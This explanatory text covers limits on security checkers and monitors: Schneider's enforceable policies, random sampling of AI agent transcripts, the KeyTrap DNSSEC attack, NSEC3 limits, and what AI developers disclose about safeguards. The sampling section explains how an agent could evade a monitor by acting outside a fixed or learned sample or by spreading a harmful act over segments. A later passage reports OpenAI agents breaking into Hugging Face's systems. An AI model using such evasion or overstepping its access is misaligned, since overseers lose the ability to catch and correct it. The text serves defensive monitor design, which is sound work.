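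*bpf* (Sun, 2025), a set of proposed changes to the kernel, suggests asking for a proof only when the verifier needs one. The kernel would send the unanswered question to an ordinary program outside the kernel, which could use powerful reasoning software that is too slow and complex to run inside it. The program would then send back a proof for the kernel to check. Another project has the compiler prepare all the proofs in advance and include them in the compiled program's file.

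A mistake in the proof checker would undermine both designs, so the checker in *Keel* is itself formally verified with a mathematical proof. A talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference in October 2026 compared several earlier approaches and raised the question of whether developers could maintain a shared set of safety rules. The kernel changes constantly, and the rules would have to change with it.

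### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

The BPF verifier and proof-carrying code check a program before it runs. A monitor can instead watch the program as it runs and stop it just before it breaks a rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce this way using only a record of what the program has done so far.

Schneider proved that a monitor that works by stopping a program can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that some bad thing never happens. The rule "send no messages after reading a file" is an example. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file. Once it has, the monitor stops the program the first time it tries to send a message.

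A monitor cannot enforce the rule that every customer who pays must eventually receive the service. However long the customer has waited, the seller might still deliver, so the seller has never definitely broken the rule. Stopping the seller's program would only ensure that the service never arrived. A monitor also cannot exactly enforce the rule that a program must not leak information, because whether a message reveals a secret depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different. Xu's tests of AI monitors, described earlier, ran into a similar problem with delivery addresses.

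A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, it cannot guarantee that nobody will wait more than ten seconds for a resource, because time keeps passing after it stops a program. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it, because a stopped program takes no more steps. This helps explain why a checker that fails closed can keep harmful items out but cannot by itself guarantee honest users an answer on time.

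Basin and colleagues (2012) extended Schneider's theory by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor that reads an AI agent's transcript the next morning can only observe the agent's actions, so it may find a violation but can't enforce even the rule about messages and files.

Schneider's result implies that a monitor with a limit can still enforce a safety property if it stops the program whenever it cannot determine whether the rule would be broken, because stopping a program never breaks a safety property. It may also stop programs that have done nothing wrong. But the rule has to cover every way of doing the forbidden thing. For example, if a program can send messages by a route that the monitor does not recognise as sending, the monitor will let them through.

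### When the monitor has little memory

Some rules require a record that can grow without limit. Schneider's example is a rule that a number must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, since that sum can become arbitrarily large. Schneider expected such rules to be rare in practice and saw no reason why monitors for real systems should need much memory.

*Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) studies monitors that record which events have occurred but not their order. These monitors can enforce fewer rules than monitors with a full history. Suppose a rule allows the events a, b, c and d only in the order a, b, c, d or the order b, a, d, c. After the first two events, the monitor has recorded only that a and b occurred. It has to allow both c and d next, because either may be correct, so it also accepts the forbidden sequence a, b, d, c.

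Many useful rules do not depend on the order of past events. One is the "Chinese Wall" policy, which bars consultants from seeing a company's files if they have already seen a competitor's. Another classifies programs by what they do, so a program that has connected to the internet counts as a browser and may no longer read the user's files. A monitor needs 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, to record which of 1,000 possible events have occurred, no matter how long the program runs, while a complete record of a long run could fill a disk.

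Fong restricted what the monitor remembered but not how much memory it had. Talhi, Tawbi and Debbabi later examined monitors with a fixed amount of memory for past events. A monitor with *b* bits of memory can distinguish at most 2<sup>*b*</sup> histories, so it will sometimes make the wrong decision if it has to tell more than that apart.

A memory limit does not have to leave a gap for attackers. A monitor that needs only 125 bytes for its rule never has to discard a record, unlike the network monitors in Ptacek and Newsham's "Sneakers" attack. Designers can sometimes avoid discarding records by choosing a simpler rule, though it will probably stop some harmless programs too.

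### What a random sample can guarantee

Many checkers can neither examine everything nor reject what they have not examined. For instance, a company that monitors AI agents may not have the computing power to examine all their work closely. It can still get a weaker guarantee by choosing at random what to examine.

Suppose that a transcript has 100 segments of equal length and a monitor can read 20 of them. If one segment is bad, the monitor misses it whenever it is among the 80 unread segments, so the probability is 80/100, or 0.80. If five are bad, the monitor has to miss all of them:

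(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

The numbers fall because each bad segment that lies outside the sample leaves one fewer unread place for the next.

Now suppose an agent does ten separate tasks and each transcript has one bad segment. If the monitor draws a new sample each time, it misses all ten with probability 0.80<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.11, so it catches at least one with probability of about 0.89.

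| How the monitor chooses 20 segments | Bad segments | Probability of missing them all |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1 | 0.80 |
| At random | 5 | 0.32 |
| At random, with a new sample for each of ten tasks | 1 in each task | 0.11 |
| The same 20 every time, known to the attacker | Up to 80, all placed elsewhere | 1 |

The monitor reads the same amount of each transcript in every row. Knowing that it reads 20% is of little use to an attacker if the sample is random, because every segment is equally likely to be chosen. But if the monitor always reads the first 20 segments, an attacker can put the harmful part in the twenty-first and be certain to evade it. The choice has to remain unpredictable until the transcript is complete. If an agent that is still working can find out which segments the monitor has chosen, a random sample is no better than a fixed one.

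To have a 95% chance of finding one bad segment in a single transcript, the monitor would have to read 95 of the 100 segments. If every task has one bad segment and the monitor reads 20 segments of each transcript, it has a more than 95% chance of finding at least one bad segment after 14 tasks.

These figures hold only if the monitor recognises every bad segment it reads. If it recognises only half, its chance of catching a bad segment falls from 0.20 to 0.10 in each task, and from 0.89 to 0.65 over ten tasks. Each bad segment must also look bad on its own, which may not be true if an agent spreads a harmful act over several. And the samples must be independent. If the monitor drew 20 positions once and used them for all ten tasks, an agent that always acted at the same point would have a 0.80 chance of escaping all ten times.

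The most important assumption is that the company can tolerate some misses. An agent that commits one bad act per task will, on average, get away with four before the monitor first catches it, or nine if the monitor recognises only half of the bad acts it reads. That may be acceptable if somebody can undo each act, but not if a single act can publish customers' medical records. For actions that could do such harm, the company needs a check that runs every time and blocks the action if the check can't finish, even if this sometimes delays honest work.

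## How limits should be set and disclosed

Before deciding whether to block, release or review items whose checks don't finish, an operator needs to know how many there will be and how many are likely to be harmful.

### How many items reach the limit

Suppose a company scans a million files a day and 0.2% of them exceed its scanner's limit, leaving 2,000 checks unfinished. Suppose also that five of those 2,000 files, or one in 400, are harmful. The table compares four ways of handling the 2,000 files.

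| What the company does | Harmless files affected | Harmful files released | Daily work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases all 2,000 | None | 5 | None |
| Blocks all 2,000 | 1,995 blocked | None | Answering complaints |
| Has people review each for five minutes | 1,995 delayed | Those the reviewers miss | 167 hours, or about 21 people |
| Runs a ten-minute scan that finishes 95% of them, then has people review the other 100 | 1,995 delayed | Those the scan or the reviewers miss | 333 machine-hours and about 8 hours of review |

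The last option needs about 14 machines and one reviewer. It works like the cascades that AI companies use, because it doesn't run the resource-intensive check on the 998,000 files that the ordinary scan could finish.

An attacker could still overwhelm the reviewers. Sending 2,000 harmless oversized files would add only 0.2% to the company's traffic but double the queue. The company can limit how many files one sender may have in the queue. It also has to decide in advance what happens to new files when the queue is full, or tired staff will decide during an attack.

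The figure of five harmful files is also hard to obtain, because the oversized files have not been fully checked. If the company releases them but thoroughly examines 100 of the 2,000 each day, it will find none of the five on about 77% of days. One clean sample is therefore weak evidence that the files are safe, but the chance of finding nothing in 20 days is below 1%.

To choose a limit, the company should record the size, nesting depth and scanning time of ordinary files. The highest few values matter more than the average, since they come from the legitimate files that will exceed a limit. These measurements go out of date. ClamAV's developers quadrupled their default file size limit partly because ordinary software had grown.

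Each time a file reaches a limit, the scanner should log the limit, how much of the file it had checked, who sent the file and what happened to the file afterwards. If the number of log entries rises from 2,000 to 6,000 a day, the details can help staff work out whether customers have started using a new file format or one sender is testing the scanner.

### KeyTrap and the cost of trying every key

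The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. A user's computer sends a query to a server called a *resolver*, which finds the answer. Under DNSSEC, the owner of a domain signs its records, and the resolver checks the signatures before passing on the answer. If the check fails, the resolver returns an error called SERVFAIL.

Each signature identifies its key partly by a short number, the key tag, but several keys can have the same tag. The standard required resolvers to try every matching key, so that one faulty key would not make a website unreachable. A later document strongly recommended trying every signature too. If a reply has *k* matching keys and *s* signatures, and none of the signatures is valid, the resolver makes *k* × *s* checks before it gives up.

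*The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (Heftrig, Schulmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces KeyTrap, an attack that exploits this rule. One reply in the tests contained 582 matching keys and 340 signatures, enough for 197,880 checks. The resolver Unbound normally needed about 811,500 processor instructions to look up a signed name, but it needed about 1.7 trillion to process the hostile reply, roughly two million times as many.

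The table shows how long a single attack request stopped each resolver from answering anyone else.

| Resolver | Time stalled | Why it differed from the others |
|---|---|---|
| BIND 9 | 16 hours 17 minutes | Went through the list of keys again each time it chose the next one |
| Unbound | 16 minutes 54 seconds | Asked for the records five more times after the checks failed |
| Akamai | 3 minutes 6 seconds | – |
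| Stubby | 3 minutes 4 seconds | – |
| PowerDNS | 2 minutes 50 seconds | – |
| Knot | 51 seconds | Had room for only 126 keys |

A resolver with several threads could still answer some users after one hostile reply, but an attacker could send enough hostile replies to occupy every thread. Knot did best because it had a limit on keys, but a single reply still caused a 51-second outage, which is long.

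The instruction to try every key dates from 1999, and BIND had followed it since 2000. ISC, the organisation that maintains BIND, rated the flaw's severity as high in its security notice *CVE-2023-50387* (2024).

### Which quantity to cap

At first, developers wanted small changes they could test quickly. Heftrig and colleagues attacked each proposed repair, and it took several rounds to find a set of caps that worked.

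| Caps tested | Result |
|---|---|
| At most 32 failed signature checks per request (Akamai) | 150 hostile requests a second still stalled the resolver |
| No failed signature checks allowed (BIND) | Stopped KeyTrap, but a related attack that forced the resolver to compute many hashes cost it over 72% of legitimate requests |
| A cap on failed checks, plus at most 4 keys with the same tag (Akamai) | Stopped the hashing attack, but replies full of valid signatures cost it over 90% of legitimate requests |
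| At most 16 failed checks and 4 keys with the same tag, plus 8 signature checks in total for the type of request used in the previous attack (Akamai) | Lost no legitimate requests at more than 10 hostile requests a second |

The early caps counted only failed signature checks, but successful checks take processor time too. An attacker could therefore use up processor time without reaching the cap by sending only valid signatures. An operator should limit the resource that runs out, or at least something that rises and falls with its use.

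Even the number of checks only approximates the work involved. In the researchers' measurements, one signature check took between 0.15 and 2.4 milliseconds, depending on the software and the type of signature. A cap on processor time would be more exact but, like any time limit, could give different verdicts on a busy machine and an idle one. A resolver could instead assign each type of check a fixed weight and cap the total, which would keep its verdicts repeatable.

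The cap of four matching keys was based on evidence about legitimate use. Heftrig and colleagues found that only two of the million most popular domains had keys with the same tag, and neither had more than two such keys. The cap is therefore twice the largest number they saw. Less popular domains might have more, but large numbers are unlikely because matching tags normally occur by accident.

Counting the matching keys also takes almost no time compared with checking a signature, so a resolver can count them first and reject a reply with too many before it checks any signatures.

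A cap also needs testing, because it may not work as intended. Knot's proposed cap of 32 failures had a programming error, and the resolver still lost over 60% of legitimate requests under attack. One proposed repair to BIND made it crash after about 70 seconds. Heftrig and colleagues found both faults by attacking the repaired software, and the developers then fixed them.

Even with caps, the patched version of Unbound still used as much processing on one hostile request as on eight ordinary ones. Heftrig and colleagues suggest that resolvers also give lower priority to requests that need a lot of processing and use a separate thread for stored answers. These measures, like Fifield's advice to cap the whole unpacking program from outside, limit the damage from unforeseen attacks.

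All the repairs violated the standard in some respect, because resolvers no longer ran every check. A domain that needed more checks than the cap allowed would become unreachable. Such domains seem to be rare, so this is a small loss compared with the benefit of keeping the resolver available to everyone else.

### Choosing the verdict before the limit is reached

During a KeyTrap attack, an operator could restore service by switching off signature checking. Heftrig and colleagues mention this as an emergency measure but warn that it would expose users to forged answers. An attacker might overload the resolver just to make its operator switch off the checks.

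RFC 9276, an older document on DNSSEC from 2022, covers a similar choice in more detail. DNSSEC can use a record called NSEC3 to prove that a name does not exist. The record contains hashes, or scrambled versions, of names that do exist, so that outsiders cannot simply read a list of them. A domain's owner can ask for extra rounds of hashing, called iterations, and every resolver that checks the record has to repeat them, so the owner decides how much work other people's machines must do.

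Hardaker and Dukhovni explain in *Guidance for NSEC3 Parameter Settings* that extra rounds of hashing bring little benefit because most names are easy to guess. The rounds also slow down the servers that hold a domain's records. A server can answer only 47% as many queries with 100 extra rounds as with none, and only 38% as many with 150. Hardaker and Dukhovni therefore tell domain owners to use no extra rounds and let resolvers set their own limit, even at zero.

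Above the limit, a resolver may fail open by returning an "insecure" answer, which treats the domain as if its owner had never signed it, or fail closed by returning a SERVFAIL error. Some resolvers might do both, using one threshold for insecure answers and a higher one for errors. The table compares such a resolver, with thresholds of 100 and 500, to one that returns an error for anything above 100.

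| Extra rounds | Thresholds of 100 and 500 | Single threshold of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | Checks the record | Checks the record |
| 101 to 500 | Answers as if the domain were unsigned | Returns an error |
| Over 500 | Returns an error | Returns an error |

With two different thresholds, anyone who can alter traffic on its way to the resolver can forge answers for domains that use 101 to 500 rounds. Hardaker and Dukhovni therefore advise operators to set both to the same value.

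That value involves a trade-off. When they wrote, resolvers could return errors above 500 rounds without causing significant problems, but their figure of 100 was for insecure answers. A single threshold of 500 would have closed the gap immediately but let hostile domains make resolvers do more work, while a threshold of 100 would have reduced that work but might have made some legitimate lookups fail. They recommend measuring what domains use and lowering the limits over time as owners reduce their settings.

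A resolver that returns an insecure answer because an NSEC3 record exceeds the limit on hashing rounds must still check the record's signature. Otherwise an attacker could raise the number of rounds above the limit and switch off the protection for any domain that uses these records. The same danger exists wherever a checker relies on an item's stated size. For example, if a scanner let through every file labelled as too large, an attacker could get a malicious file past it by changing the label.

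The resolver should also send error code 27, "Unsupported NSEC3 iterations value". SERVFAIL by itself could mean a forged record, a broken server or a mistake with a key. With the code, whoever investigates can see that the domain's owner can fix the problem by changing one setting. A resolver that ignores the reply without checking its signature must not send the code, presumably because it can't be sure that the iterations value is genuine.

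Many owners also pay another company to run backup servers for their domain. Hardaker and Dukhovni recommend that these companies advertise their limits and that owners test the backup servers after changing the number of rounds.

### The case for keeping a limit secret

An attacker who does not know a limit has to look for it, which takes time. An operator who notices the test files can study them and perhaps close the account that sent them. Secrecy can also give defenders time to prepare a repair. Heftrig and colleagues reported KeyTrap privately in November 2023 to a group that grew to 31 participants, who had about three months to prepare repairs before the details became public. An immediate announcement would have left every major resolver exposed.

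The secrecy around KeyTrap was meant to end once fixes were ready. A limit is much harder to keep secret for as long as a product is in use, as the measurement of malware sandboxes' time limits showed. Attackers often do not need the exact figure and can make a file too large for most scanners, as GoFlateLoader's makers did.

Secrecy helps more when an attacker has to stay close to a boundary. For example, a classifier may block any text that scores above a certain value. Someone who wants a harmful answer has to disguise the request enough to score below that value, but too much disguise makes the model's answer worse. Knowing the score would help the attacker find the right amount of disguise. Without it, they may lose an account with each failed attempt.

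### The case for publishing it

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Kerckhoffs's principle* has since become a general rule in computer security. Designers should assume that attackers will learn how a system works, and should rely only on secrets that are easy to change.

A file checker that fails closed satisfies this principle even when its limits are public. A checker that fails open does not, because its protection depends on attackers not finding the limit. Operators can best fix this by blocking or reviewing items that exceed the limit instead of passing them. Some can't do so because it would affect too many legitimate items, and they have a valid reason to disclose less publicly.

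Honest users also need to know about limits. A writer who knows that a site accepts at most 16 KB can divide a story into parts. A company that knows its firewall reads only the first 8 KB of a request can block longer requests or check them another way. Without that knowledge, the company may rely on protection it doesn't have. Attackers have a strong incentive to measure a secret limit, but most customers will never measure it, so secrecy can leave customers knowing less than attackers.

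Publication also lets outsiders look for mistakes, but they may not find any. The rule behind KeyTrap was in a public standard for about 25 years. Some experts had worried about matching key tags, and a student project had tried to find an attack, but developers did not act until Heftrig and colleagues demonstrated one. Publication is therefore a poor substitute for paying somebody to test the limits.

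### What each audience needs

The strongest arguments for and against disclosure concern different information. Users need to know the limit and what happens beyond it, while attackers would gain most from knowing exact detection thresholds, unrepaired faults and where a monitor will sample next. An operator can therefore publish the limits and keep those details confidential. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the information among the caller (the person or program that submits an item), the operator, an independent auditor and the public.

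| Information | Caller | Operator | Auditor | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The limit and the verdict beyond it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a particular check finished, and which limit stopped it | For their own items | Yes | Yes | Totals only |
| Share of items or activity checked | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores at which a classifier blocks or flags an item | No | Yes | Under controlled access | No |
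| Which samples a monitor will draw | No | Only after drawing them | Only after the monitor has drawn them | No |
| Faults in the checker | When users must act | Yes | Yes | After repair |

A company can publish the share of each transcript that its monitor reads and keep secret only which randomly chosen parts it reads, much as a cipher's method can be public while its key stays secret. The company's staff don't need to know the selection in advance, and it is safer if they don't, because an AI agent working inside the company might read their messages.

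Telling callers that a check is unfinished helps honest callers more than attackers. Honest callers can shorten the item or ask for a review. Model Armor gave application developers that choice when it began marking such results as skipped instead of returning an ordinary result. The message could also confirm to an attacker that an attempt at evasion worked, but the attacker gains nothing from it if the operator blocks unfinished items, and can often see that the item arrived if the operator releases them.

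### Disclosing the safeguards around AI models

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the training that shapes a model's behaviour and the safeguards that catch violations, such as monitors and classifiers. A description of the training will usually not reveal a specific weakness, but details of a safeguard could help hostile users or a misaligned model evade it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that companies publish a general account and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted evaluators through secure channels.

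They also name four disclosures that would bring large benefits with little burden or risk. One is the share of changes to a company's model training systems that a human expert reviews, along with the reviewing methods. From the share, outsiders can learn how much goes unreviewed without an attacker, or a model, learning which changes nobody will review.

They acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify what a company reports. Pressure to publish details of its internal governance might also discourage a company from examining its own practices closely. Confidential reports reduce the second problem, but the public must then rely on whoever reads them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, require developers to send confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of AI.

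The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, makes a similar division. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

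Companies that sign up to the chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, describing all its safety measures and their limitations. They may redact this report only where national security law requires it. A monitor's token limit, or the share of activity it never receives, would fit under "limitations". The companies must also keep a more detailed description of the safety measures and provide it on request.

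The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Companies publish a summary only if it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks, and they may remove anything that would make a safeguard less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. This protects real secrets, but it also lets companies decide first what counts as a secret. Customers and researchers can't check the summary against the full report, as the AI Office can.

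OpenAI reserves a similar right. In its Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the company promises information about the safeguards on its high-risk models, but says it may redact or summarise that information "to protect intellectual property or safety". Both reasons are defensible, but a reader of the published version cannot tell whether a missing figure would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company.

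Anthropic's 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 describes many of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. According to METR (2026), one of its researchers then spent three weeks attacking some of these systems with Anthropic's help and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic fixed some of them, and none seriously undermined the report's main claims. The researcher also had extensive access to internal systems, so the exercise is better evidence for outside testing than for publication alone.

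Reviewers can sometimes assess an argument from its published text alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an independent review of Google DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that a risk is acceptably low. The review was possible because Google DeepMind had published the case, and the reviewers want other developers to publish theirs.

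### How much evaluators see and what they may publish

Evaluators who test a safeguard need more information about it than the public does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of information. At the minimal level, evaluators receive a list of the safeguards and of known types of weakness. At the substantial level, they also receive measurements of how well the filters work, how they are designed and the thresholds at which they act. At the comprehensive level, they also get direct access to the classifiers and to the data used to train the model to refuse harmful requests.

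Giving evaluators more access makes it easier for them to find faults but also creates more ways for information to leak. An evaluator might store a list of successful attacks carelessly, or carry knowledge from one company to a competitor. The paper recommends temporary accounts, access only to what the work requires, and records of everything an evaluator opens. Other industries already use such precautions with their auditors.

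Companies and evaluators also have to agree on who controls the published report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The company could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings just because they are unfavourable. The evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether any removal affected their conclusions. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators on roughly these terms, though promising access does not settle the rules for redaction.

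A 2026 investigation at OpenAI shows how such a statement can work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) does not tell readers what information OpenAI removed, but it opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, none of it was important to the conclusions.

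The statement covers only what the investigators had seen. As *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out, they could not question the model or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. An evaluator's report therefore needs to list what the evaluators could not examine, as well as what the company removed.
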